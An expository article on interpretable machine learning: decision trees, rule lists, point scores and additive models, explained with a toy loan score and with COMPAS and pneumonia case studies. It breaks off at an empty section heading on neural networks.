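# Interpretable models and input-modification methods for understanding machine-learning predictions

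## What does it mean to read a model, imitate it or probe it?

Interpretable machine learning is a branch of computer science that studies how people can understand the predictions of computer models. A predictive model takes in facts about a case and returns an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will repay or that a patient will die. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) define a model as a fixed function that turns an input into a prediction, given a set of numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers, typically with a program that adjusts them until the predictions match the known outcomes of past cases as closely as it can. On this view, a neural network and Newton's law of gravity are the same sort of object and differ mainly in size.

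A loan score small enough to check by hand will do as an example. It has two features (a feature is one input that a model uses): A, a steady job, and B, low debt. Each is 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not. The score is

f = 2A + B + 3AB

and the lender approves anyone who scores 5 or more.

| Steady job (A) | Low debt (B) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | refuse |
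| 0 | 1 | 1 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | approve |

The last term adds its 3 points only when the applicant has both features. It is therefore an interaction, which is an effect of two or more features together that differs from the sum of their separate effects. Methods for explaining predictions differ a good deal in how they treat those 3 points.

Anybody can follow this loan score from input to output. A model is opaque, or a black box, when people cannot do that. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two possible reasons. Some functions are too complicated for any human to comprehend. A neural network passes its input through many layers of multiplication, and a single prediction can take millions of multiplications (Molnar, *Methods Overview*, 2025). Other functions are secret. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool,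 in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS is proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect its formula, whether or not it is complicated. The loan score would also become a black box if the lender stopped publishing it. Publishing a secret formula lets people inspect it, but does little to help them understand a complicated one.

### Why accuracy is not enough

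The usual test of a model is its accuracy, meaning how well its predictions match real outcomes on cases not used in training. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that people ask for an interpretation when this test leaves out something they care about. One of his examples is a model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. This was correct for the hospital records, in which asthmatics died less often because doctors treated them more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept those patients alive. More testing on records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those records all contain the same pattern. A doctor who could see how the model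 used asthma in its predictions would have spotted it.

People who test systems for safety also worry about inputs that the test data do not contain. Lipton mentions image classifiers that mislabel pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice. He also mentions credit scores, which applicants can raise by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. This does not improve their ability to repay, so a model that was accurate on last year's borrowers may stop being accurate once enough people do it.

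In the United States, the law also requires creditors to disclose the principal reasons for refusing an application, according to the official commentary of the CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator. Under Regulation B, the rule that the commentary explains, it is not enough to tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. European law takes a different approach. In *Automated credit assessment*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) considered the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that such a person must be able to understand which of their data were used in the decision and how. Telling them how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but merely giving them the algorithm would not.

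*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that a Colorado law taking effect on 1 January 2027 will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan, and to let them correct mistakes. A lender could supply a list of the data, a list of reasons for the denial, or an account of what would have changed the decision without supplying the other two.

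### Three strategies

A lender with some years of repayment records could train a model that people can read, such as a short decision tree or a points score, and use it to make lending decisions. The training program must search only among models of that form. Such a model is called interpretable because its own form lets a person follow how it reaches its predictions.

Suppose instead that the lender has an opaque model and wants to keep it. An analyst can run many applications through it, record the scores, and train a readable model, called a surrogate, to reproduce them. The surrogate may look just like the tree the lender could have trained on repayments, and the same software may have produced it. But it learned from the opaque model's predictions rather than from what borrowers did, so it is evidence about that model and only indirectly about borrowers.

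To probe a model, the analyst changes something in an application, resubmits it and records how the score changes. This requires no second model. Each deliberate change is called a perturbation. *Methods Overview* describes the general procedure as sampling some data, intervening on them, collecting the model's predictions for the altered data, and aggregating the results. An outsider could probe a secret loan score this way if the lender's system accepted invented applications.

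Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, grouped imitation and probing together as ways to explain a model while treating it as a black box. One can learn an interpretable model on its predictions, perturb its inputs and see how it reacts, or do both, as their method LIME does. Their position paper argued that insisting on readable models sacrifices too much flexibility and accuracy. For example, judging whether a sentence expresses a favourable opinion involves too large a vocabulary for any short set of rules, even before accounting for negation. If the explanation is separate from the model, an engineer can replace the model without retraining the people who use the explanations. The explanation can also be in words even where the model computes on long strings of numbers, and people can compare two very different models in the same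 terms.

Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that explanations of single predictions may be inconsistent with one another, because a flexible model can use the same feature differently in different cases. They also conceded that a black box may be unacceptable where law or ethics requires an exact explanation, however good the approximation. Rudin, by contrast, would replace the opaque model when the decisions are high-stakes.

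Usage in this field varies, but most writers treat training a readable model as an alternative to explaining an opaque one after training. They usually class surrogates and probing as post hoc (after-the-fact) methods, since the analyst applies them to a model that already exists. Surrogates and probing require only the ability to query the model, while some other post hoc methods examine the model's internal workings, for instance to find which images most strongly activate one unit of a neural network.

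The boundary between readable and opaque models is not firm. A large ensemble of decision trees is generally considered opaque, but *Methods Overview* notes that if each tree is limited to one split, the ensemble becomes something like a sum of one curve per feature, which people can read.

The words "interpretable" and "explainable" are even less settled. In *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*, Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026) tabulate definitions from thirteen works. One equates the two terms. Another reserves "explainability" for models that are incomprehensible by themselves, and a third makes interpretability depend on the person, so the same model may be interpretable to one reader but not to another. Gambhir and colleagues instead use "interpretability" for a model's structure and "explainability" for whether that structure connects with existing scientific knowledge.

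### What makes a model readable

Lipton replaced the single word with three more precise notions. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model (a weighted sum of features) arrives at a unique solution, but they have no comparable guarantee in advance for deep neural networks.

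The loan score is simulatable in a few seconds. It is also decomposable. The first term clearly means "two points for a steady job", but that is not the job's full effect on the score, because the 3AB term also depends on it. Algorithmic transparency does not apply, because nobody trained the score.

Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are inherently readable. With enough features or depth, any of them can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A tree can be far too big to take in as a whole and still decide each case through a short path of questions. Even in a small linear model, the weights can change with the choice of features. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

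How much of a model a person can read depends partly on the person. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one case in which users found 41 rules overwhelming and another in which a user patiently worked through 29,050. Researchers who need a working standard tend to set a limit themselves. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its decision trees.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely used survey, turned the three notions into levels, on which any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton did not rank them this way, and there is reason to doubt the ranking, because a person can step through a five-line formula without knowing how its author arrived at it.

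### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

A local explanation describes why the model made one prediction, such as a particular applicant's score of 2. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all inputs, such as how low debt generally affects scores.

They also differ in how their success is judged. Fidelity is how well a surrogate's predictions match those of the model it imitates. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, define it as 1 − L, where L is the average disagreement between surrogate and model over the data. If the loan score approves people who then default, it is inaccurate. A surrogate that reproduces all four of its scores has perfect fidelity and the same faults. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, therefore insists on assessing fidelity and the model's accuracy separately.

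He also shows that a fidelity figure means little without knowing which inputs it averages over. He trained a small neural network on artificial data, picked 50 points where it was almost undecided, and fitted a simple surrogate around each. The average squared gap between the surrogate's probability and the network's was 0.054 over the whole surrounding region but 0.109 close to the point the surrogate was meant to explain.

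An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model relies on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that most of the literature defines faithfulness only informally, as reflecting the model's actual reasoning. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with fidelity, which is how closely an explanation reproduces the model's decisions. To show the difference, Lakkaraju and Bastani wrote a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender. They then had an algorithm search for simple rules that would imitate the classifier's decisions without using either feature, and that would include features legal experts like to see, such as earlier jail terms. This can work because features are correlated. If the permitted features together carry enough information about race, rules that never mention race can still reproduce decisions that depend on it. Lakkaraju and Bastani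 prove that even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can mislead in this way. In their user study, experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier after seeing the sanitised rules than after seeing the classifier itself.

That surrogate was built to deceive, so it shows that such a mismatch is possible, not how often it happens. A surrogate can also mislead by accident, and in the other direction, by showing a dependence that the original model may not have. Rudin writes that ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. She thinks it quite possible that COMPAS does not depend on race, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. Lending has the same difficulty. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a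 November 2026 warning from the US Federal Reserve that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. A steady job makes up half of the loan score above.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls a surrogate "faithful" if its predictions equal the model's on every input of interest. This definition could hide the problem if the inputs of interest are the defendants who actually come before the courts, because a set of rules that omits race could satisfy it. Probing could catch the omission, because changing only a defendant's race changes the classifier's answer for some defendants but never changes the rules' answer.

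The drawback is that such a defendant may resemble nobody in the training data. An input like that is off-distribution, and the model's response to it may be weak evidence of how it treats ordinary cases. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* therefore counts an explanation as faithful only if the model's training included altered inputs of the kind used to explain it.

Even a faithful explanation of an accurate model explains only the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that making the model more accurate or the explanation more faithful will not turn the explanation into an account of how the world works, because neither property is measured against how the world works. The pneumonia model illustrates their argument. A faithful explanation would report that asthma lowers the predicted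 risk of death, and the prediction was accurate for the patients in the records. But it does not follow that asthma protects people from pneumonia, and seeing why required knowledge of how hospitals treat asthmatics.

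## How is a readable model learned from a table of data?

Lenders, courts and hospitals record many of their past cases in tables, with a row for each case, a column for each feature and a last column for the outcome. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe learning a readable model from such a table as minimising the average error on past cases plus a penalty for whatever makes the model hard to read, within any limits the users set. For tables, the penalty is usually on the model's size, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

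One rule of thumb is to use trees and rule lists when the features are categories that interact in complicated ways, and sums of curves when the features are continuous and interact at most in pairs.

### Growing a tree one split at a time

A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no tests, called splits. Each route through the tests ends in a leaf, which holds one prediction. For the loan example, a tree could first test for a steady job and refuse anyone without one. It could then test the rest for low debt and approve only those who have it. That tree has two splits and three leaves.

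The standard way to grow a tree is CART, which dates from 1984. CART is greedy, meaning that it chooses each split to make the resulting groups as unmixed as possible, without considering what later splits could do. One common measure of mixing is Gini impurity, the chance that two cases drawn at random from a group have different outcomes.

Suppose the four kinds of loan applicant are equally common and the tree is meant to predict the decision. One applicant in four is approved, so the impurity at the start is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. Splitting on the job produces one group that is all refusals, with impurity 0, and one that is half approvals and half refusals, with impurity 0.5. Their average impurity is 0.25. Splitting on debt gives the same average, so CART can split on either feature first. It then splits the mixed group on the other feature, which produces the three-leaf tree.

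CART would have failed here if it had counted errors instead. The first split would have shown no improvement, because the best predictions after it are still wrong for one applicant in four.

Impurity can also miss useful splits. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have either a job or debt, but not both. Splitting on either feature leaves two groups that are both half approved, so neither split appears to help. If a third column matches the outcome slightly more often than chance, CART will split on that column first. It may then have to test both job and debt on each side, and end up with eight leaves where four would do. CART prunes unnecessary leaves afterwards, but it never goes back to replace a bad split. Van der Linden, van den Bos and Demirović (2026), in *Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees*, cite a 1974 proof that greedy trees can be arbitrarily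 larger than the best tree.

In Rudin and colleagues' example using Monk 2, a classic test dataset, CART grew a tree with 16 leaves that was right on 69.4% of new cases. A program that searched for the best tree found one with 9 leaves that was right on 73.2%. This is only one dataset, so the difference may not be typical. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* cites several studies in which optimal trees gained a few percentage points in accuracy on new cases.

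### Searching for the best tree

The program that found the smaller tree is GOSDT (pronounced "ghost"), which Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*. It gives every tree a cost:

cost = error rate + λ × number of leaves

The user chooses λ, the penalty for each leaf. At λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects more than one case in a hundred. On the loan example, the candidates compare as follows.

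| Tree | Error rate | Leaves | Cost | Cost at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 + λ | 0.35 |
| Split on job only | 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 + 2λ | 0.45 |
| Split on job, then debt | 0 | 3 | 3λ | 0.30 |

The three-leaf tree scores better than refusing everyone when 3λ is less than 0.25 + λ, or when λ is below 0.125. Above that, the optimal tree under the formula refuses everyone, which is useless to the lender. A proof of optimality is therefore useful only if λ is well chosen.

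There are too many possible trees to check them all, and finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. GOSDT reduces the search by ruling out large groups of trees at once. It scores each tree by its errors plus λ for each leaf, and keeps track of the complete tree with the lowest score so far. For each partly grown tree, it calculates a lower bound on the score of any tree that could grow from it. Some leaves of a partial tree are final, so their errors will remain, and further growth can only add leaves. The errors in the final leaves plus λ for each existing leaf therefore give a lower bound. If this bound is no lower than the best score so far, GOSDT drops the partial tree and every tree that could grow from it.

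Suppose λ = 0.1 and the search has already found the three-leaf tree, which has an objective value of 0.30. A partial tree splits applicants by whether they have a job, and its one final leaf refuses everyone who does. That leaf misclassifies a quarter of all applicants, so the bound is 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45. Because this is above 0.30, GOSDT can discard the tree without trying any further splits of the applicants who don't have jobs. It can also skip every tree with four or more leaves, since the leaf penalty alone would be at least 0.4.

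Lin and colleagues tighten the bounds further by having GOSDT count unavoidable errors before it starts. If two applicants have identical features but one repaid and the other defaulted, every tree will be wrong about one of them.

GOSDT also avoids solving the same problem twice. Testing job and then debt leads to the same group of applicants as testing debt and then job, and the best way to split a group doesn't depend on how the applicants got there, so GOSDT stores its results by group. The best cost for a group is the lower of two values: the cost of leaving it as a leaf, and the lowest total, over all possible splits, of the best costs for the two resulting groups. During the search, the upper and lower bounds on the cost of the whole tree converge. When they meet, the user has the best tree and a proof that no other tree has a lower cost. A user who stops early learns how far from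 optimal the tree could be. CART doesn't provide these bounds, so its users cannot tell whether a poor result comes from the data, the choice of a small tree or a bad split near the top.

Continuous features are the main difficulty. GOSDT accepts only yes-or-no features, so it has to turn an income column into many tests, one for each threshold between neighbouring values. Each added test multiplies the number of possible trees. Some earlier programs saved time by ignoring thresholds between neighbouring cases with the same outcome, but Lin and colleagues built a small dataset on which this shortcut lowers the best achievable accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

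Later work has mostly focused on speed. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) gives GOSDT guesses taken from a larger model, an ensemble of 40 one-split trees. On the COMPAS records and credit data from the scoring company FICO, the method reached the same accuracy as a commercial optimal-tree program in less time. SPLIT, a 2025 method described in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, uses exact search near the top of the tree and greedy splits near the leaves.

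Van der Linden and colleagues worked with continuous features directly, putting 18 search strategies into one program and running them with a 15-minute limit. (They apply the penalty λ to each split instead of each leaf. This doesn't change which tree is best, because these trees always have one more leaf than splits.) For trees up to three tests deep, their program was about 110 times faster than Quant-BnB, an earlier method for continuous features. GOSDT ran out of memory in every experiment. With larger depth limits, every strategy ran out of time on nearly all the datasets.

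The quality of the tree a search returns when time runs out is therefore important. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) points out that many of these searches, if interrupted, leave an incomplete or lopsided tree that can be worse than a greedy one. Its method starts from the greedy tree and gradually widens the search around it. Van der Linden and colleagues found that this method gives good trees early but could not prove any of them optimal within the time limit, even on a dataset that other methods finish in milliseconds. Their preferred strategy, which balances its effort between the two sides of each split, did better both at finding good trees early and at proving optimality.

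*Literati* (2026) extends the search to more flexible trees, in which one split can cut a feature at several points, so that very low and very high values can follow the same branch. It proves that the search finds the best such tree if it runs to completion.

As of late 2026, it is practical to prove that a shallow tree is optimal for a table of moderate size. For deeper trees, users generally get a good tree without that proof.

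### Rule lists and the COMPAS records

A rule list is a tree with only one long branch. Its if-then rules are in a fixed order, and the first rule that fits a case determines the prediction. A default at the end covers any case that no rule fits. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presented CORELS, a program that finds the best rule list in much the same way as GOSDT finds trees. It minimizes the error rate plus λ for each rule, not counting the default.

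They tested it on COMPAS records that ProPublica had obtained from Broward County, Florida, covering defendants who were scored before trial in 2013 and 2014. The task was to predict which defendants would face a new charge within two years. Of the 6,907 people with complete records, 46% did. The program built about 122 candidate conditions from 13 yes-or-no features. Each condition had one or two parts, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male".

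Even three rules can be chosen and ordered from 122 conditions in about 1.8 million ways, and with λ set to 0.005, the penalty alone still allows lists of up to 100 rules. CORELS shrinks the problem in several ways. The errors made by the first few rules, plus their penalties, give a lower bound on the total errors and penalties of every list that begins with those rules. A rule that applies to fewer than 0.5% of the defendants can't be worth its penalty. Two partial lists with the same conditions in a different order cover the same people, so CORELS keeps only the better one.

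The result was usually this list:

1. If the defendant is 18 to 20 and male, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Angelino and colleagues ran the method ten times, each time training on nine tenths of the records and testing on the remaining tenth. Seven runs produced this list or a reordering of it, and the other three added one rule. On average, the lists' predictions were correct for about 66.5% of the people in the test sets. COMPAS was correct for about 66.0%, if a medium or high score counts as predicting a new charge. The difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. Logistic regression, random forests and other standard methods were about as accurate.

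Predicting "no new charge" for everybody would have been right 54% of the time, so none of these models is impressive. COMPAS can require answers to more than 130 questions, yet on these records it was no more accurate than a model using only age, sex and prior offences. The comparison is limited because CORELS was trained on records from the same county where it was tested, and because reducing the ten-point COMPAS score to yes or no discards some of its information.

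When the researchers added race to the features, none of the best lists used it. Yet the lists, like COMPAS, wrongly predicted new charges for black defendants more often than for white ones. Because the list is so short, the likely reason is easy to find. The list depends on little besides age and prior offences, and black defendants in these records were younger on average and had more prior offences (4.4 against 2.6). This doesn't settle whether it is fair to use those features, but people can debate that once they know what the features are.

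The list is proven optimal only for the training records, the candidate conditions and the chosen λ, not for future defendants. Proving that the list is optimal takes much longer than finding it. On records of police searches in New York, with λ = 0.01, CORELS found the best list in 0.008 seconds but needed about 70 seconds to prove that nothing was better. At λ = 0.0025, it needed almost half an hour. The number of candidate conditions grows exponentially with the number of features, so CORELS can handle hundreds of thousands of rows but only a modest number of columns.

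### Point scores

According to Angelino and colleagues, Goel and colleagues had already used the New York records to build a different kind of readable model, meant to give officers a simple way to judge whether a person they had stopped was carrying a weapon. Goel and colleagues began with a regression on 7,705 variables, cut it to 98, kept the three with the largest weights and rounded those weights to whole numbers. An officer would give 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for a suspicious bulge and 1 for sights and sounds of criminal activity, and search anyone whose total reached a threshold.

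Rounding made the score easy to use but left few thresholds to choose from. With a threshold of 1, officers would have searched people in over 30% of the recorded cases. With a threshold of 2 or more, they would have found less than a quarter of the weapons. Rule lists from CORELS gave results between these two, finding at least 40% of the weapons while searching in well under a quarter of the cases.

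Rounding can do even more harm when a model has many small weights. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a model with weights of 5.3 and 6.1 on two features and weights between 0.05 and 0.31 on many others. Rounding to whole numbers turns all the small weights into zero, although together they may have mattered a lot.

The alternative is to search among whole-number weights from the start. A method called SLIM, which Ustun and Rudin published in 2016, minimises

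error rate + λ × (number of features used) + a tiny penalty on the size of the weights

with every weight restricted to a set of whole numbers, such as −10 to 10. The tiny penalty only breaks ties. It favours 1 and 2 over 2 and 4, which would rank everyone in the same order. Rudin and colleagues reproduce a score of this kind for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep.

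| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 4 |
| Body mass index of 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index of 40 or over | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |

Anyone with more than 1 point should go for a diagnostic test. A 62-year-old woman with none of the other features has −2 points and needs no test. If she develops high blood pressure, her score rises to 2 and she should be tested. A doctor can work this out without a calculator and easily see what would change the result.

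In the loan example, a point score that gives one point for a steady job and one for low debt, and approves applicants with more than 1 point, reproduces all four decisions. It needs no interaction term, because only an applicant with both features exceeds the threshold. But its totals of 0, 1, 1 and 2 differ from the original scores of 0, 2, 1 and 6, so a point score can reproduce every decision and still be wrong about how close each applicant was to the threshold.

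RiskSLIM, a later version, estimates probabilities instead of giving only a yes or no. It replaces the error rate with the logistic loss, which penalises wrong predictions more heavily the more confident they are. Each extra point then multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If 1 point corresponds to a 15% risk, 2 points correspond to about 32%. Doctors in intensive care units use a RiskSLIM score called 2HELPS2B to make treatment decisions.

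Rudin and colleagues reported in 2021 that such methods could handle thousands of cases and tens of features within an hour, which is slow for a doctor who wants to adjust the requirements and try again. FasterRisk, from 2022, does not prove that its scores are optimal. It builds promising scores one feature at a time, rounds the weights carefully and gives the user a range of good scores to choose from.

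### Adding up curves

A point score can give 4 points for being 60 or over, but it treats people of 60 and 90 alike. A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces the fixed points with a curve for each feature:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve that depends on one feature. To make a prediction, the model adds β₀ and one value from each curve. The link function g converts between this sum and the expected outcome. If the outcome is a number, such as the loan score, g can leave it unchanged. If the outcome is a probability, g usually converts it to log odds, so that the sum can take any value while the probability stays between 0 and 1.

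People can read a GAM by plotting its curves. In a diabetes model, for example, one curve shows how predicted risk changes with blood glucose, and glucose affects the prediction only through that curve. If every feature is yes-or-no, each curve reduces to two values and the GAM becomes a weighted sum. Point scores are therefore a small, simple kind of GAM.

A plain GAM cannot represent an interaction. The loan score is 2A + B + 3AB, where A is a steady job and B is low debt. A steady job adds 2 points for someone with high debt and 5 for someone with low debt. An additive model has to use one number for both, and when the four cases are equally common, the best choice is the average, 3.5. By the same reasoning, low debt gets 2.5. A constant of −0.75 makes the average prediction equal the average score, so the best additive fit is −0.75 + 3.5A + 2.5B.

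| Steady job | Low debt | True score | Additive fit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.75 | +0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 | +0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 5.25 | −0.75 |

It is off by 0.75 in every case, which is never enough to change a decision. One extra term for the pair makes it exact by adding 0.75 when the two features agree and subtracting 0.75 when they differ.

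### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

Microsoft Research developed the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a modern GAM. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes its training loop. The program starts with a constant prediction and computes how far off it is for each case. It fits a very small tree to those gaps using only the first feature, multiplies the tree's output by a small fraction, the learning rate, and adds the result to that feature's curve. It then recomputes the gaps and repeats these steps with the next feature, cycling through all the features many times.

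On the loan table, the constant is the average score, 2.25. Applicants without a job average 1.75 below that, and applicants with one average 1.75 above it. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the job curve by a tenth of these gaps, −0.175 and +0.175. The program then does the same for debt, where the average gaps are −1.25 and +1.25. Each round removes a tenth of the remaining gaps, so after 50 rounds the curves are within about half a per cent of their final values. Those values differ by 3.5 points for the job and by 2.5 for debt, the same as in the best additive fit.

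Because each small tree uses only one feature, the program can discard the trees at the end and keep only the curves, stored as lookup tables.

After fitting the single-feature curves, the program looks for pairs of features that explain some of the remaining error and adds terms for the most useful pairs. An analyst can also pick the pairs with the help of an opaque model. Each pair term is a two-way table, which people can view as a heat map. Finally, the program repeats the procedure on subsamples of the data and averages the curves, which makes them less dependent on a few unusual cases.

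A newer approach avoids the loop. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes GAMformer, a pre-trained neural network that takes in a new table and estimates all the curves in a single pass.

In the benchmarks that Liyanage and Thayasivam report, EBMs perform about as well as XGBoost, a popular but opaque ensemble of trees. How they compare with other readable models depends on the task. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were fairly consistently the best at predicting a number. For yes-or-no outcomes, the ranking of methods changed from one dataset to another, and a dataset's characteristics did not help predict which method would do best. The methods that explicitly search for small models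 also took considerably longer to train.

### The pneumonia study

The best-known case for additive models is the pneumonia study by Caruana and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), and it began with a decision not to use a more accurate model. In the mid-1990s, a large American project had compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks did best. Their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.)

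But another method in the project had learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, the pattern that Lipton traced to more aggressive treatment. The neural networks were trained on the same patients and had presumably learned the same pattern. The project's members chose logistic regression for use on patients because, although they thought they could have fixed the asthma problem in a neural network, they couldn't tell what other problems of this kind it contained.

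Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a GAM that included pair terms, a forerunner of the EBM. The data covered 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom had died, with 46 features for each. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. The GAM had an AUC of 0.858 with pair terms and 0.854 without them. Random forests, a large ensemble of trees, reached 0.846 and logistic regression 0.843. The differences are small, but on these data the readable model predicted no worse than the random forests.

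The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a visible term that lowered the predicted risk. The plots also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, though doctors would expect both, like asthma, to raise it. The explanation is probably similar, since such patients tend to get care sooner or get more of it. Researchers on the 1990s project had feared further problems of this sort but could not look for them.

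A GAM is simple to repair because each term can be changed without affecting the others. Caruana and colleagues proposed deleting the asthma term or having medical experts redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. A neural network can't be repaired this way because no single part of it corresponds to asthma.

The redrawn value has to come from medical judgement because the hospital records include few asthmatics who went without the extra care. For the same reason, the edited model will probably look slightly less accurate when tested on those records, so anyone who judged the edit by test accuracy alone would undo it.

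### Correlated features and crowded models

The pneumonia repair works only if the asthma term contains the whole effect of asthma, which it may not when features are correlated. Suppose the loan table had a second job column that exactly copied the first. The additive fit could assign all 3.5 points for a steady job to the first column, 1.75 to each, or 5 to one and −1.5 to the other. Each applicant would get the same prediction from all three models, so no test of accuracy could distinguish them. But their plots would give a reader quite different ideas about how much a job matters.

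Liyanage and Thayasivam write that the EBM mitigates this problem by training on one feature at a time. This does stop one column from getting all the credit. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first column closes a tenth of the gap and the copy closes a tenth of what remains, so they end up with about 1.84 and 1.66 points. This split is sensible, but it comes from the training loop, because the table contains no information about how to divide the credit. Someone who looked at only one of the two curves would think a job was worth about half of what it is.

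Two columns are rarely exact copies of each other, but they often overlap in part. If an analyst deleted the asthma column before training, the program could assign part of the lower risk to wheezing or another feature common among asthmatics. The problem would remain and be harder to spot. It is safer to keep the column during training and edit its term afterwards.

One of Liyanage and Thayasivam's experiments raises the same issue. They trained an EBM to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then tuned its settings to make its predictions more equal between men and women. Sex fell from the fourth most important feature to the tenth, while the AUC fell only from 0.929 to 0.928. They take this as evidence that the model relies less on sex. It may, but the census data also include whether a person is a husband or a wife, and a model can infer sex from that.

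A model with interactions can also be written in more than one way. The formula 2A + B + 3AB and the additive fit with its pair term give identical scores, but a job on its own is worth 2 points in the formula and 3.5 in the additive fit. Both figures are correct, because the first is for applicants with high debt and the second is an average over both kinds of applicant. To interpret the number, a reader has to know which convention the software uses.

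Trees and rule lists have a similar problem. If two features carry nearly the same information, a small change in the data can determine which one the model includes and which it leaves out. Angelino and colleagues found that their lists stayed nearly the same across the ten runs at the settings they highlight, but they varied more when a smaller λ allowed longer lists.

A GAM can have too many plots for most people to keep in mind, even if each one is clear. A GAM for the pneumonia data has 46 curves, plus any of 1,035 possible pairwise interactions that are included. Analysts can add penalties that remove weak curves and smooth the rest, but Rudin and colleagues warn that penalties of the usual kind, when strong enough to remove most curves, distort the ones that remain. People also do not always prefer the smallest model. Rudin and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people resist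 very simple explanations of things they know are complicated, and they suggest that it might be better to build a loan model from several small models, such as one for length of credit and one for past defaults.

The standard EBM package allows terms that combine three or more features but does not plot them in its overview, so someone could study every plot and still not know everything that goes into a prediction.

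## Can neural networks for images and language be built to be readable?

Trees, point scores and additive curves are readable because each column of a table has a fixed meaning. "Prior offences" means the same thing in every row, so a person can understand a rule about it. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is also a row of 150,528 numbers, but none has a fixed meaning. The same pixel may show a beak in one picture and sky in the next, and a small movement of the camera changes nearly all the numbers. A generalized additive model with a curve for every pixel would therefore be unreadable, even though it has the same form as a readable model of a table.

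Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token carries more meaning than a pixel, but that meaning depends on the tokens around it. For example, "bad" counts against a film in a review, but "not bad" counts in its favour. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out, ideas also tend to span several tokens, so no single token is the right place to look for them.

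Designers of readable networks therefore let an ordinary neural network process the raw input and try to make a later stage readable. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts a design as intrinsically interpretable only if the network computes its output through the readable parts, so that changing them changes the output. A separate program that detects concepts inside a trained network doesn't qualify, because the network may not use those concepts.

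### Predictions that pass through named concepts

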